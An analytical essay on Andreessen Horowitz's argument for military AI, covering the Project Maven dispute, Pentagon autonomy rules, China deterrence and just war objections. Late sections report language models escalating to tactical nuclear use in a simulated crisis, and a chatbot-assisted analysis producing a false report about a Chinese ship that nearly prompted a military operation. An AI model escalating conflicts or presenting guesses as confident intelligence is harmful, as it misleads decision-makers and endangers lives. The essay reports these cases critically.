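# Andreessen Horowitz's case for military AI and the dispute between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

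## Project Maven and the argument that technologists should work with the military

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. They had worked together in the 1990s at Netscape, the web browser company. The firm's American Dynamism practice invests in companies that a16z says "support the national interest", in fields such as aerospace, defence, public safety and manufacturing. Many of these companies sell to the government, so the firm stands to profit when the armed forces buy from start-ups. This financial interest is a reason to check the firm's factual claims with some care, but not to think its arguments wrong.

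The practice began around the start of 2022. Horowitz explained why in a November 2025 conversation, Ulevitch, Boyle and colleagues' *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*. He and Andreessen thought the United States was falling behind. They knew both the companies they were funding and those that sold the country its missiles and aircraft carriers, and they judged that the arms makers lagged in technology. They had no plan to address this until David Ulevitch, a partner at the firm, proposed hiring Katherine Boyle, an investor who had moved to California from Washington. Boyle brought both the idea and the name.

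All four argue in that conversation that American technologists should build for the armed forces. Horowitz calls Google's 2018 decision to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven a "watershed".

### Google's part in Maven, and the revolt against it

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). It wanted machine learning to help its analysts get through the large amount of video that drones were recording. Google was one of the contractors. Employees who objected described its software in a letter that Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) printed in full. They wrote that the software detected vehicles and other objects in "wide area motion imagery" (footage from an airborne camera that captures a large area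 at once), tracked their movements and sent the results to the Pentagon.

The objections began inside Google. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war* recounts that employees questioned the contract at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended it. Greene assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. Google also told the press that its work was for "non-offensive uses only".

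The New York Times reported in early April 2018, in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The count later came close to 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned in May, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Academics joined in through the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers.

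The employees asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

Google chose not to renew the contract, which met the demand about Maven. On policy the employees got less than they wanted. The AI principles that Google published in June 2018 ruled out AI for weapons, and AI for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. They did not rule out military work, as Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, pointed out at the time. The gap between "weapons" and "warfare technology" is a wide one. A program that labels trucks in drone video is arguably not a weapon, so the principles may well have left room for another Maven. (Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.)

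### Where image analysis ends and an autonomous weapon begins

People could oppose Maven in 2018 without believing it was a killer robot, and the letter does not call it one. But people often conflate Maven with killer robots when they argue about it, so the official definitions are useful.

The Pentagon's rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has picked. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and time the shot, so long as a person controls the choice of target.

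Under the directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator picks a group for it to attack, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a selected group.

The Pentagon's main safeguard on machine targeting is a directive that exempts systems that are not weapons. Google's Maven software analysed images for people to review, so the directive did not cover the work that worried Google's engineers.

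For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is weaker than a rule that a human must approve each strike. Judgement about when and where to release a weapon can satisfy it. The remaining requirements are more concrete:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
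- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or go back to an operator.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text told reporters that the directive does not prohibit "the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

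The rules are now unsettled. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest update. By then, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had warned about a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI that "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement, although the memo did not amend the directive itself.

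On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop and reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable and asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. The update was due in early September and was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

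### The firm's argument

Andreessen and Horowitz begin their argument with history. Andreessen says that from the 1950s to the 1990s, the big American technology companies had large defence businesses and assumed they shared a mission with the country. He made his own first sales call to the Pentagon in 1994, and he and Horowitz held top secret clearances for years. Horowitz traces the alliance further back, to professors who urged their students to skip the doctorate and start companies that would help the war effort.

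Andreessen dates the start of the break between Silicon Valley and the military to the period after Vietnam, when universities shut out military recruiters and Stanford gave up its military research. He cites the 1985 film *Real Genius*, in which students are horrified to find that the laser they are building is a weapon. He is struck that they never ask whether the weapon might be useful. The Iraq war added a reason to distrust the people who decide on wars. He thinks that over the last 15 years, people on each side of political disagreements came to see the other side as immoral. Maven came near the low point of the relationship between Silicon Valley and the military. Pichai described the episode to Horowitz as a revolt by the international AI community.

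Andreessen responds with a broader question, whether America is "in aggregate a force for good in the world". If it is, he argues, and if the alternative is a world shaped by Chinese communism, then American strength matters more than the rights and wrongs of a particular programme. More modestly, he adds that the government will have military capabilities whatever engineers think of them, and that everyone is better off if those capabilities are good.

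Horowitz makes the main moral argument. Friends of his from the football team in Berkeley joined the services, and he says that people like them risk their lives to protect everyone else, while the protesters would deny them the best and safest equipment. "And that's your moral position?" he asks. Ulevitch makes the same argument about police officers and first responders, saying that withholding good tools from them "just seems wrong".

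### How good is the history?

Silicon Valley and the military were allies in the Valley's early years. Military and space programmes bought most of the early integrated circuits, and without those orders the Valley would have developed more slowly or somewhere else.

Andreessen's timeline is less convincing. He says the partnership was almost uncontroversial until the 2000s, but most of his evidence for the break comes from the 1970s and 1980s. Stanford's trustees founded the Stanford Research Institute in 1946, and the university separated from it in 1970 after students protested against its war research. Andreessen instead says the university set up the institute in the 1970s to offload its military work. People in and around Silicon Valley were already fighting over weapons work while the companies were happily selling to the Pentagon.

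The "original values of Silicon Valley" that Andreessen wants to restore were the values of its companies, while a tradition of refusing military work grew up a few miles away on campus. The change in 2018 seems to have been that the people refusing were engineers whom Google badly needed to keep, rather than students. Horowitz partly concedes the link to campus when he observes that the universities that produced the alliance also produced the ideas behind the revolt.

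None of that refutes the case for working with the military, but it means history cannot settle the question, since both sides can cite precedents.

### What the employees had on their side

Andreessen calls the opposing arguments "emotional in nature and very thinly substantive", after warning that he is about to be "totally unfair". He supports the charge with a story about an unnamed San Francisco company, not about Maven. The company's employees were outraged that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used its services. The chief executive brought in a former border security official from the Obama administration to explain the issues, and three people came. a16z's 2025 announcement of the conversation merges this story with the Maven dispute, so a reader would think the three people were Google employees. Low attendance at another company's talk about a different agency is very weak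 evidence about the Google letter.

The letter makes several arguments in about a page, though parts of it are emotional ("Never jeopardize that. Ever."). It describes what the software does. It quotes Greene's assurance that the technology will not be used to fly drones or launch weapons, and replies that this rules out only "a narrow set of direct applications" and that the Pentagon, once it has the technology, could easily use it to help with those very tasks. It answers the objection that Microsoft and Amazon are also involved by saying that Google's reach into the lives of billions of users makes its position different. It warns that Google will lose public trust and find it harder to hire because of the contract. It also states the principle that a company cannot "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties.

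The letter is weaker on its opening claim that Google should not be in the business of war, which it never argues for. It doesn't address deterrence, soldiers, or whether better image analysis might spare civilians whom a tired analyst would have mistaken for fighters. Readers who think national defence is honourable work will find little in it to change their minds. Andreessen has a case on that point, though the letter is missing a premise rather than lacking substance.

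The employees' position is stronger than their letter because it does not depend on pacifism. An engineer who joined Google to improve image recognition had not chosen to work on weapons, as someone who joins Raytheon does, but found that the same work could now help pick out people for a drone to strike. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that these "are not people who are necessarily expecting to work" for a defence contractor. General-purpose technology makes the problem worse, since nearly anyone who improves the model contributes to every use of it.

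Greene could promise what the software was for, but not what the Pentagon would do with it after delivery, and the engineers had no way to find out. The same worry appears in the 2018 letter. A Google DeepMind researcher expressed it more explicitly about a later Pentagon contract, telling Beatrice Nolan in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that staff wonder whether their systems will serve purposes that they consider dangerous and cannot verify.

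An engineer can fully accept Andreessen's claim that America is a force for good and still decline to work on a particular military programme, just as a patriotic doctor can decline to work in a prison. Andreessen would reply that people get lost in the heat of specific cases and should look at the whole. But engineers work only on specific cases, and a judgement about the whole does not tell them which to take.

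Horowitz's argument that technologists have a duty to equip soldiers is harder to rebut. If soldiers are going to fight anyway, bad equipment will kill some of them, and an engineer who could have prevented those deaths but stayed out to keep a clear conscience bears some responsibility. But the argument counts the danger to the people who use the equipment, while the letter was about "potentially lethal outcomes" for the people under the drone. Soldiers are also owed good equipment by their country, not by Google in particular, unless nobody else can supply it.

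### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company that the letter had named as the sort of firm Google should not resemble, took up the work. Maven grew from a tool for labelling video into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, meaning an established programme with its own place in the defence budget. CSIS reports that it is now in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Army and the Marine Corps each have their own arrangements to use it.

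The employees were therefore right about where the technology would go. CSIS, a mainstream defence think tank, describes the Maven Smart System as built for "intelligence and targeting". It argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software of this kind once it can choose targets and direct weapons at them without an operator. Greene could truthfully say in 2018 that Maven launched nothing, but eight years later CSIS considers the software that chooses targets more important than the drones that carry out the strikes.

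Google's refusal did not stop Maven. It may have slowed the programme for a while, though it is unclear by how much. The refusal did change Google, which kept its weapons pledge for more than six years and, according to Beatrice Nolan, became wary of defence projects in general.

a16z can fairly say that one company's refusal only decides who gets the contract. But the same fact weakens Horowitz's complaint. If Palantir stepped in, the soldiers got their software, and Google's engineers did not abandon them. Refusal cannot be both futile and a betrayal, at least not to the same degree. It comes closest to a betrayal when the company that walks away has something no rival can match, which is also when it has the most power to change what the military does.

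Google's managers also seem to have learned from Maven. Laura Nolan says the company later closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which has made it harder for employees to organise. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 contract, but Google went ahead with it. Horowitz had already noted the company's return to defence work the previous November, saying, "We're in a happy place there."

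## Would American military AI deter China?

Andreessen Horowitz claims that enough AI-guided weapons would keep China from attacking Taiwan. This is a larger claim than its case for equipping soldiers well, because good equipment is worthwhile even if it has no effect on whether a war starts. *No Man Left Behind* (2026) gives the fullest version of the deterrence claim. It is by Penny, Oliver and Chen, who all work on defence at the firm.

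Penny and colleagues read the history of war as a growing distance between weapon and target, from the stick to the rifle to the bomber. Nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy whole civilisations from afar. Because they were too destructive to use, they kept the great powers from fighting each other directly for eighty years, though wars went on in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. Penny and colleagues conclude that "capability prevents catastrophe more reliably than restraint without it".

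They expect swarms of cheap, AI-guided drones to dominate the next century of war as airpower dominated the last, and they think China is ahead in making them. China would not open a war over Taiwan with a 1944-style landing, in their view, but with cyberattacks, propaganda and drone swarms over command posts, hoping to break Taiwan's will before any visible fighting. Only "a credible American autonomous capability" would make Beijing decide against it. (Their argument that machines should die in place of soldiers is a separate, moral one.)

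Deterring China is a conventional aim. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day" (The Nation, 2024).

### What Ukraine shows about cheap drones

The main example is Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from sheds on trucks that unwitting drivers had taken deep into Russia. Penny and colleagues say the raid destroyed or damaged 41 strategic bombers and caused $7 billion in losses, at a cost "in the thousands of dollars".

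Those are roughly Ukraine's own figures, and Ukraine's count of 41 aircraft included surveillance planes as well as bombers. American officials told Reuters that week that the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. The stated cost is too low even at the essay's own prices. At $400 to $500 each, 117 drones come to between $47,000 and $59,000, not counting the trucks or a year and a half of preparation. The exchange still hugely favoured Ukraine. But Spiderweb was more like a commando raid than a contest of mass, and it worked on aircraft that an unsuspecting enemy had parked in the open. It is also a poor example of autonomy, since Ukrainian pilots flew the drones by remote control, with software to take over when the signal failed.

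The price of $400 to $500 for a first-person-view drone (one that a pilot steers through its camera) matches other reports from Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones fail to reach their targets. Each drone that does reach its target therefore costs between $1,000 and $2,500, which is still cheap for a guided weapon.

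Distance is a bigger problem for the argument. These drones usually fly 10 to 20 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Taiwanese troops could use them against a landing, but an American force coming from farther away would need drones with a much longer range, which cost far more. A Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted in The New Republic's *A.I. Won't Transform War. It'll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer*, also found that most small drones from American start-ups "failed to perform in combat" in Ukraine.

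### The production race

Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) wrote in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* that "production is deterrence," and warned that some key American munitions would run out within a week in a war with a major power. Seth Jones had reached the same figure in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) for long-range anti-ship missiles in a war over Taiwan, so the firm's warning is well supported.

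The case is weaker in its estimates of China's manufacturing capacity. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin wrote that China's manufacturing base outproduces America's "by orders of magnitude". World Bank figures put Chinese manufacturing at somewhat less than twice the size of American manufacturing by value, though the gap is orders of magnitude wide in some goods, such as merchant ships. Penny and colleagues claim more narrowly that China can make about ten times as many drones as all NATO countries together, citing "open-source estimates" that they don't name. That is plausible, because Chinese companies dominate the world market for small commercial drones, but the comparison leaves out Ukraine, which is not in NATO and makes millions of drones. Factories that make camera drones would also have to be adapted to make weapons that can survive jamming.

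The 2025 text also describes China as "preparing to invade Taiwan as early as 2027". American intelligence officials have said that Xi Jinping told his forces to be ready by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to invade.

The firm's remedy is to buy attritable systems, meaning weapons cheap enough that losing many of them is acceptable. Penny and colleagues want the Pentagon to buy them "like ammunition, not like aircraft carriers", and they cite the F-35 fighter as the cautionary case: superb, expensive and scarce. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin proposed five changes to the way the Pentagon buys:

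- It should look for a commercial product before it commissions a new one.
- Officials should manage a portfolio of programmes, so that they can buy what works rather than what someone chose years ago.
- Rules on past performance should stop favouring companies merely because they already hold contracts.
- More companies should qualify for the lighter rules that apply to newcomers.
- Procurement staff should have incentives to take sensible risks.

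These would help the start-ups that a16z funds, but they address a real problem. In 2023 Hicks promised that within two years the Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat, but the Pentagon ended up with hundreds.

Buying faster would not be enough, though. In the 2025 conversation on Silicon Valley and defence, Ulevitch and colleagues discussed the supply chains of the firm's own companies. Anduril, the defence start-up, needs motors that come from China, and there is a similar problem with the minerals in batteries. An arsenal that depends on Chinese parts would be hardest to replace in a war with China, which it is supposed to prevent, because Beijing could stop shipments on the first day. Ulevitch concludes that investors should also fund motors, mines and batteries. That would take much longer than rewriting procurement rules.

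### When a build-up deters and when it provokes

If the United States does build the force, whether it deters China depends on how Beijing compares attacking with waiting, and the build-up can change the prospects of both.

Let p be the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning, B the value it puts on victory, and C the cost of fighting. An attack is worth p × B − C. A rational government attacks if that is more than the value of waiting. Take B = 100 and C = 40, and let waiting be worth 10 at first. (The numbers are made up to show the logic.)

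| Situation | p | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American build-up | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | Attack |
| Build-up finished, future looks tolerable | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | No attack |
| Build-up finished, rival still pulling ahead | 0.4 | 0 | −5 | Attack |
| Build-up announced but not yet in the field | 0.6 | 20 | −5 | Attack |

The second row shows a16z's argument, which is sound but incomplete. American drones lower China's chance of winning, so China waits. In the third row, the same drones fail to deter China because it now expects its position to worsen every year and would rather fight at poor odds than at worse ones later. When waiting is worth 10, China does better by attacking if p is above 0.5. When waiting is worth −5, that threshold falls to 0.35, so the American force has to be much stronger to deter China.

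The fourth row is the most worrying because it describes the years between the announcement and the arrival of the weapons. Speeches and budgets lower the value of waiting immediately, but p falls only when the weapons arrive. Attacking beat waiting by 10 before the announcement, and beats it by 25 during those years.

Japan in 1941 is the standard historical case. Its leaders knew that American shipbuilding would soon leave Japan hopelessly behind, and an oil embargo was draining its reserves, so they attacked a country they did not expect to beat in a long war. Penny and colleagues mention Pearl Harbor only as an example of aircraft striking from a distance.

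America could still build a force that is visibly good at sinking an invasion fleet and not much else, which would lower p without giving Beijing much new to fear. The "overwhelming superiority in autonomy" that Penny and colleagues ask for would probably lower both p and the value of waiting. They never discuss the value of waiting or how America might keep it high, for example by reassuring Beijing that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan.

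### The nuclear analogy

Penny and colleagues rely heavily on the example of nuclear weapons. Andreessen's 2023 essay for a16z, *Why AI Will Save the World*, does too, crediting these weapons with helping to prevent a third world war. The essay also calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest AI risk and proposes Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union as the answer.

But by their own account, nuclear weapons kept the peace because they were too destructive to use. They praise drones for being cheap, expendable and made to be used. Strategists would say the two deter in different ways. A nuclear arsenal deters by threatening punishment. C is enormous and p hardly matters, because the attacker could lose its cities even if it won the battle. A drone force deters by threatening to make the attack itself fail, which strategists call denial. Denial can work, and it is arguably the better plan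 for Taiwan because it doesn't require threatening mass murder. But eighty years without nuclear war is evidence about punishment, and conventional forces have failed to deter many times in that period.

Denial also depends on the attacker believing that the defence will work. Everyone could see a nuclear test, but it is hard to show how good a drone's software is without helping the enemy to defeat it. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones constantly to keep up with jamming. Penny and colleagues think the United States has already demonstrated its capability. They write that American operations against Iranian and Venezuelan targets "demonstrated autonomy at strategic effect", and that Beijing's silence "was calculation, not indifference", but silence would fit almost any theory. The best-documented use of AI in the Iran war was to support commanders rather than to act autonomously.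 Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the tools sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders.

Another objection is that a country with a temporary lead will be tempted to strike before its rival catches up. Penny and colleagues reply that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them after Japan surrendered. They argue that such a lead produces leverage rather than war.

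The reply shows that a lead does not make an attack inevitable, but it rests on a single, unusual case. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and perhaps fifty in mid-1948, which was not obviously enough to defeat the Soviet Union, and its nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. Leaders would have had to kill hundreds of thousands of people to exploit that monopoly, whereas a lead in drones would offer them many smaller and more tempting uses.

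More importantly, the reply is about what the leading country does, while in the third and fourth rows of the table the country that attacks is the one falling behind. The American monopoly is weak evidence about that danger, because the Soviet Union was exhausted after the war and was catching up anyway. The reply also weakens the essay's own case for alarm, since if a lopsided advantage rarely leads to war, a Chinese lead should be less frightening too. Penny and colleagues can answer only that the Chinese state lacks American restraint, so their argument depends more on a judgement about the two governments than on a general rule about weapons.

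### Escalation that nobody chose

Wars can grow out of mistakes and misread signals as well as from deliberate choices. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a war game by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American military. Human players ran a crisis in Asia in which the United States, China and their neighbours all had widespread AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. According to the summary reposted by DefenceTalk, deterrence has mostly been a matter of humans trying to understand other humans. Now each side must also predict how the other's machines will act and how those machines will interpret the actions of its own.

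Wong and colleagues also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because replacing people with machines can look like a weaker commitment. This bears directly on a16z's case. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling asked what the few thousand American soldiers in Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have forced Washington to fight. Losing drones bought as ammunition would not create the same pressure. But a president who risks fewer lives may be more willing to come to Taiwan's aid, and Beijing may know it. It is unclear which effect is larger. One wargame from 2020 cannot settle the question, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more.

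The general fear is of a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this risk, as well as the risk that changed perceptions of the balance of power will by themselves set off escalation. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, raised the problem with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, he asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" He thinks nobody has a good answer.

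Language models raise a slightly different worry because they would advise or plan rather than shoot. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing, but all-out nuclear war was rare.

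The result is striking but easy to overstate. Payne did not compare the models with human players in the same game, a model may treat a simulated crisis as a game to win, and stronger models have since replaced all three that were tested. No government is known to have given a chatbot authority over nuclear weapons. The study is more useful as evidence against assuming that a model will calm the people it advises.

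### AI advisers and the Chinese ship

That assumption is close to what Andreessen promised in 2023. He argued that wartime leaders make terrible decisions because they are under pressure and short of information, and that AI advisers would help them decide better, "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed" (quoted by Shin (2023) in Fortune). The firm has kept to this view. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, George and Schimpf (2025) present AI as a way to sort through masses of data and make better strategic decisions. Penny and colleagues go further. They imagine refighting the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, where American commanders wrongly believed their bombardment had destroyed most of the defenders, and write that an AI targeting system "cannot make the same error".

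In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI tool helped to produce a different error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that a false report had circulated in the American military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's story, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, armed Americans were planning to board it and military aircraft were already in the air.

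Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) recounts that an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the report was wrong shortly before the planned operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess, since the plan was to board the ship, not sink it, and nobody knows how Beijing would have reacted.

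People have made nearly the same mistake without AI. In 1993, American intelligence agencies insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none. The dispute lasted weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection.

The 2026 case moved faster, and the report may also have looked more reliable than it was. According to *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter account of CNN's story, the chatbot mixed public shipping data with classified intercepts, and the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. If so, the officers who later received the report were reading a guess in a format they had learned to trust.

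Defenders of military AI can reasonably point out that a person did catch the error. But there is evidence that people check less when they work with these tools. Defense One (2026) reported on Wharton research that found users of language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and on a Princeton paper that found flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Volume also makes checking harder. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models raised the number of targets that the Maven Smart System could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Commanders still make the final decision, but the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

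Andreessen could still be right in the long run, because better models, used by analysts who know the models' weaknesses, may well make fewer mistakes than tired people do. But his claim was about leaders under pressure and short of information, and people are least likely to check what an adviser tells them in those conditions.

### Who learns to use it first

Some critics doubt that this technology will matter as much as its supporters and opponents think. A RAND study for the Air Force found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence failures rather than cause them, and that marginal improvements in capability "are rarely if ever decisive". The danger is greatest when several technologies together make old problems worse. The study also partly supports a16z's case, warning that American deterrence would become weaker and less stable if the country fell behind in technology,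 concepts and doctrine.

Technology is only one item on that list. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that new technologies win wars only when armed forces build new ways of fighting around them, and that the Pentagon has no methodical effort to do so. Part of the reason is bureaucratic, since new ways of fighting make some existing weapons and their operators' careers less important. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, cautions that AI's commercial success may be a poor guide to how the same systems perform in combat. AI has done well in peaceful commerce, where data is plentiful and the rule of law holds, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and lawless.

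Scharre considers AI more important than these critics do, but his view of the competition in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is compatible with theirs. He argues that AI spreads so quickly that neither country can expect to keep a large technical lead for long, and that the advantage goes to the country whose institutions are better at adopting it.

a16z half agrees. One summary on a16z's defence reading list predicts that no "single breakthrough system" will decide future wars, and that the speed at which one side can field and adapt many systems will. This is more believable than the talk of decisive superiority, and it makes the case for procurement reform stronger than the case for any particular drone. But the five reforms are about buying. A military can buy a great many drones quickly and still not know how to fight with them, and China's generals, who have not fought a major war since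 1979, have the same problem.

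## The moral case for autonomous weapons and the objections to it

The moral argument in *No Man Left Behind* would hold even if American drones deterred nobody. Penny and colleagues begin with an American F-15 that came down over Iran. The United States spent more on recovering the stranded Americans than any narrow calculation could justify, and they think it was right to. They build their case on the belief behind that rescue:

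1. A democracy asks young men and women to put themselves between the country and its enemies.
2. It asks under a covenant. The state will send them only when necessary, and it will then give them every advantage that might bring them home.
3. Machines can take over some of the lethal work that soldiers do.
4. A government that sends a 19-year-old to die where a machine could have done the job has therefore broken the covenant.

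The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a similar duty in his 2010 paper *Moral Predators*. He argued that commanders do wrong if they order someone to take a lethal risk that a just mission does not require, and concluded that armies should use drones wherever drones work as well as crewed aircraft.

But Strawser was defending drones that people fly by remote control, and the four steps justify taking the soldier off the battlefield but not taking people out of the decision. To justify a weapon that picks its own targets, Penny and colleagues need cases where remote control fails, perhaps because the enemy jams the signal or there are more drones than pilots. Ukraine has many such cases, but even there an operator can often choose the target and let the drone finish the attack alone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, describes such drones in Jacobin's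 *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026).

Penny and colleagues have a stronger case on rescue. Near Bakhmut and Avdiivka, vehicles could survive only seconds in the open by day, so Ukrainian units fitted stretchers to agricultural drones and sent remote-controlled vehicles to bring back the dead, because the alternative was to leave people behind. Critics of autonomous weapons don't object to this. Penny and colleagues reply that rescue and attack need the same technology, which is largely true, but an army can build rescue robots without arming them.

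### Just war theory and the people on the other side

The covenant covers what a state owes its own soldiers. Penny and colleagues say much less about what it owes anyone else, which matters when they discuss Hiroshima. They write that the bomb killed roughly 80,000 people and "brought a generation of American servicemen home alive". Most of the dead were civilians. If a state's only duty were to spare its own soldiers, those deaths would not count against the bombing.

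Just war theory supplies the missing limits on when governments may go to war and how they may fight. A government may go to war only for a just cause, as a last resort and with a reasonable chance of success. Once at war, its forces may attack only military targets, and the harm they expect to do to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. The philosopher Michael Walzer added that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians.

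Katherine Boyle and Trae Stephens wrote about just war theory in a July 2026 article for The Washington Post. Stephens co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. He is not an a16z partner, though the firm has invested in Anduril. Boyle also claims that precise weapons spare civilians, and a16z's case depends heavily on that claim. If it is true, a state can use these weapons to fulfill its duties to both soldiers and civilians. Otherwise, a state that sends machines may be protecting its soldiers at the expense of people who never agreed to fight.

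The roboticist Ronald Arkin has a better argument for Boyle's conclusion than any in *No Man Left Behind*. He argues that a frightened soldier may shoot first at a figure who turns out to be a farmer, but a robot can wait because it has no life to protect. On this view, machines could carry the extra risk that Walzer asks of soldiers. An army might not program an expensive robot to wait, but it would more plausibly do so with cheap, expendable ones.

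In his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Craig Albert discusses in War on the Rocks, Pope Leo XIV writes that just war theory "is now outdated" and that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Stimson (2026), in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, replies that the theory restrains war rather than licensing it. Albert and Wiley (2026), in *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*, look for a way to preserve both an American advantage and the sanctity of life. The disagreement over just war theory probably matters less for how weapons may be used than for when a country may go to war. Even a country fighting in strict self-defence needs rules about whom it may attack, and those rules would look much like the ones in just war theory.

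Penny and colleagues answer the moral objections that autonomous weapons make war easier to start and that they remove the human reluctance to kill. They do not answer three others, which concern mistaken targets, responsibility and the need for human judgement.

### Does sparing soldiers make war easier to start?

Casualties restrain elected leaders, so a president who can fight without losing soldiers may fight more often. Penny and colleagues reply that nobody says Kevlar or the medevac helicopter encourages war, and that refusing to minimise casualties to preserve political restraint "is not a coherent moral position".

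Penny and colleagues are right that nobody should keep soldiers in danger as a check on their own government, but their comparison of autonomous weapons with Kevlar is weaker. Body armour makes each soldier somewhat less likely to die, but a president who sends troops wearing it must still expect some of them to be killed. Penny and colleagues promise that autonomy can honour the covenant "completely". The comparison becomes less apt as autonomous weapons get closer to that goal, because a president can then expect fewer deaths among the troops.

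There is some evidence that lower risk to troops makes it easier to use force. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little risk of casualties. In survey experiments for their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support force when it meant drones rather than ground troops, though the effect depended on what the mission was for.

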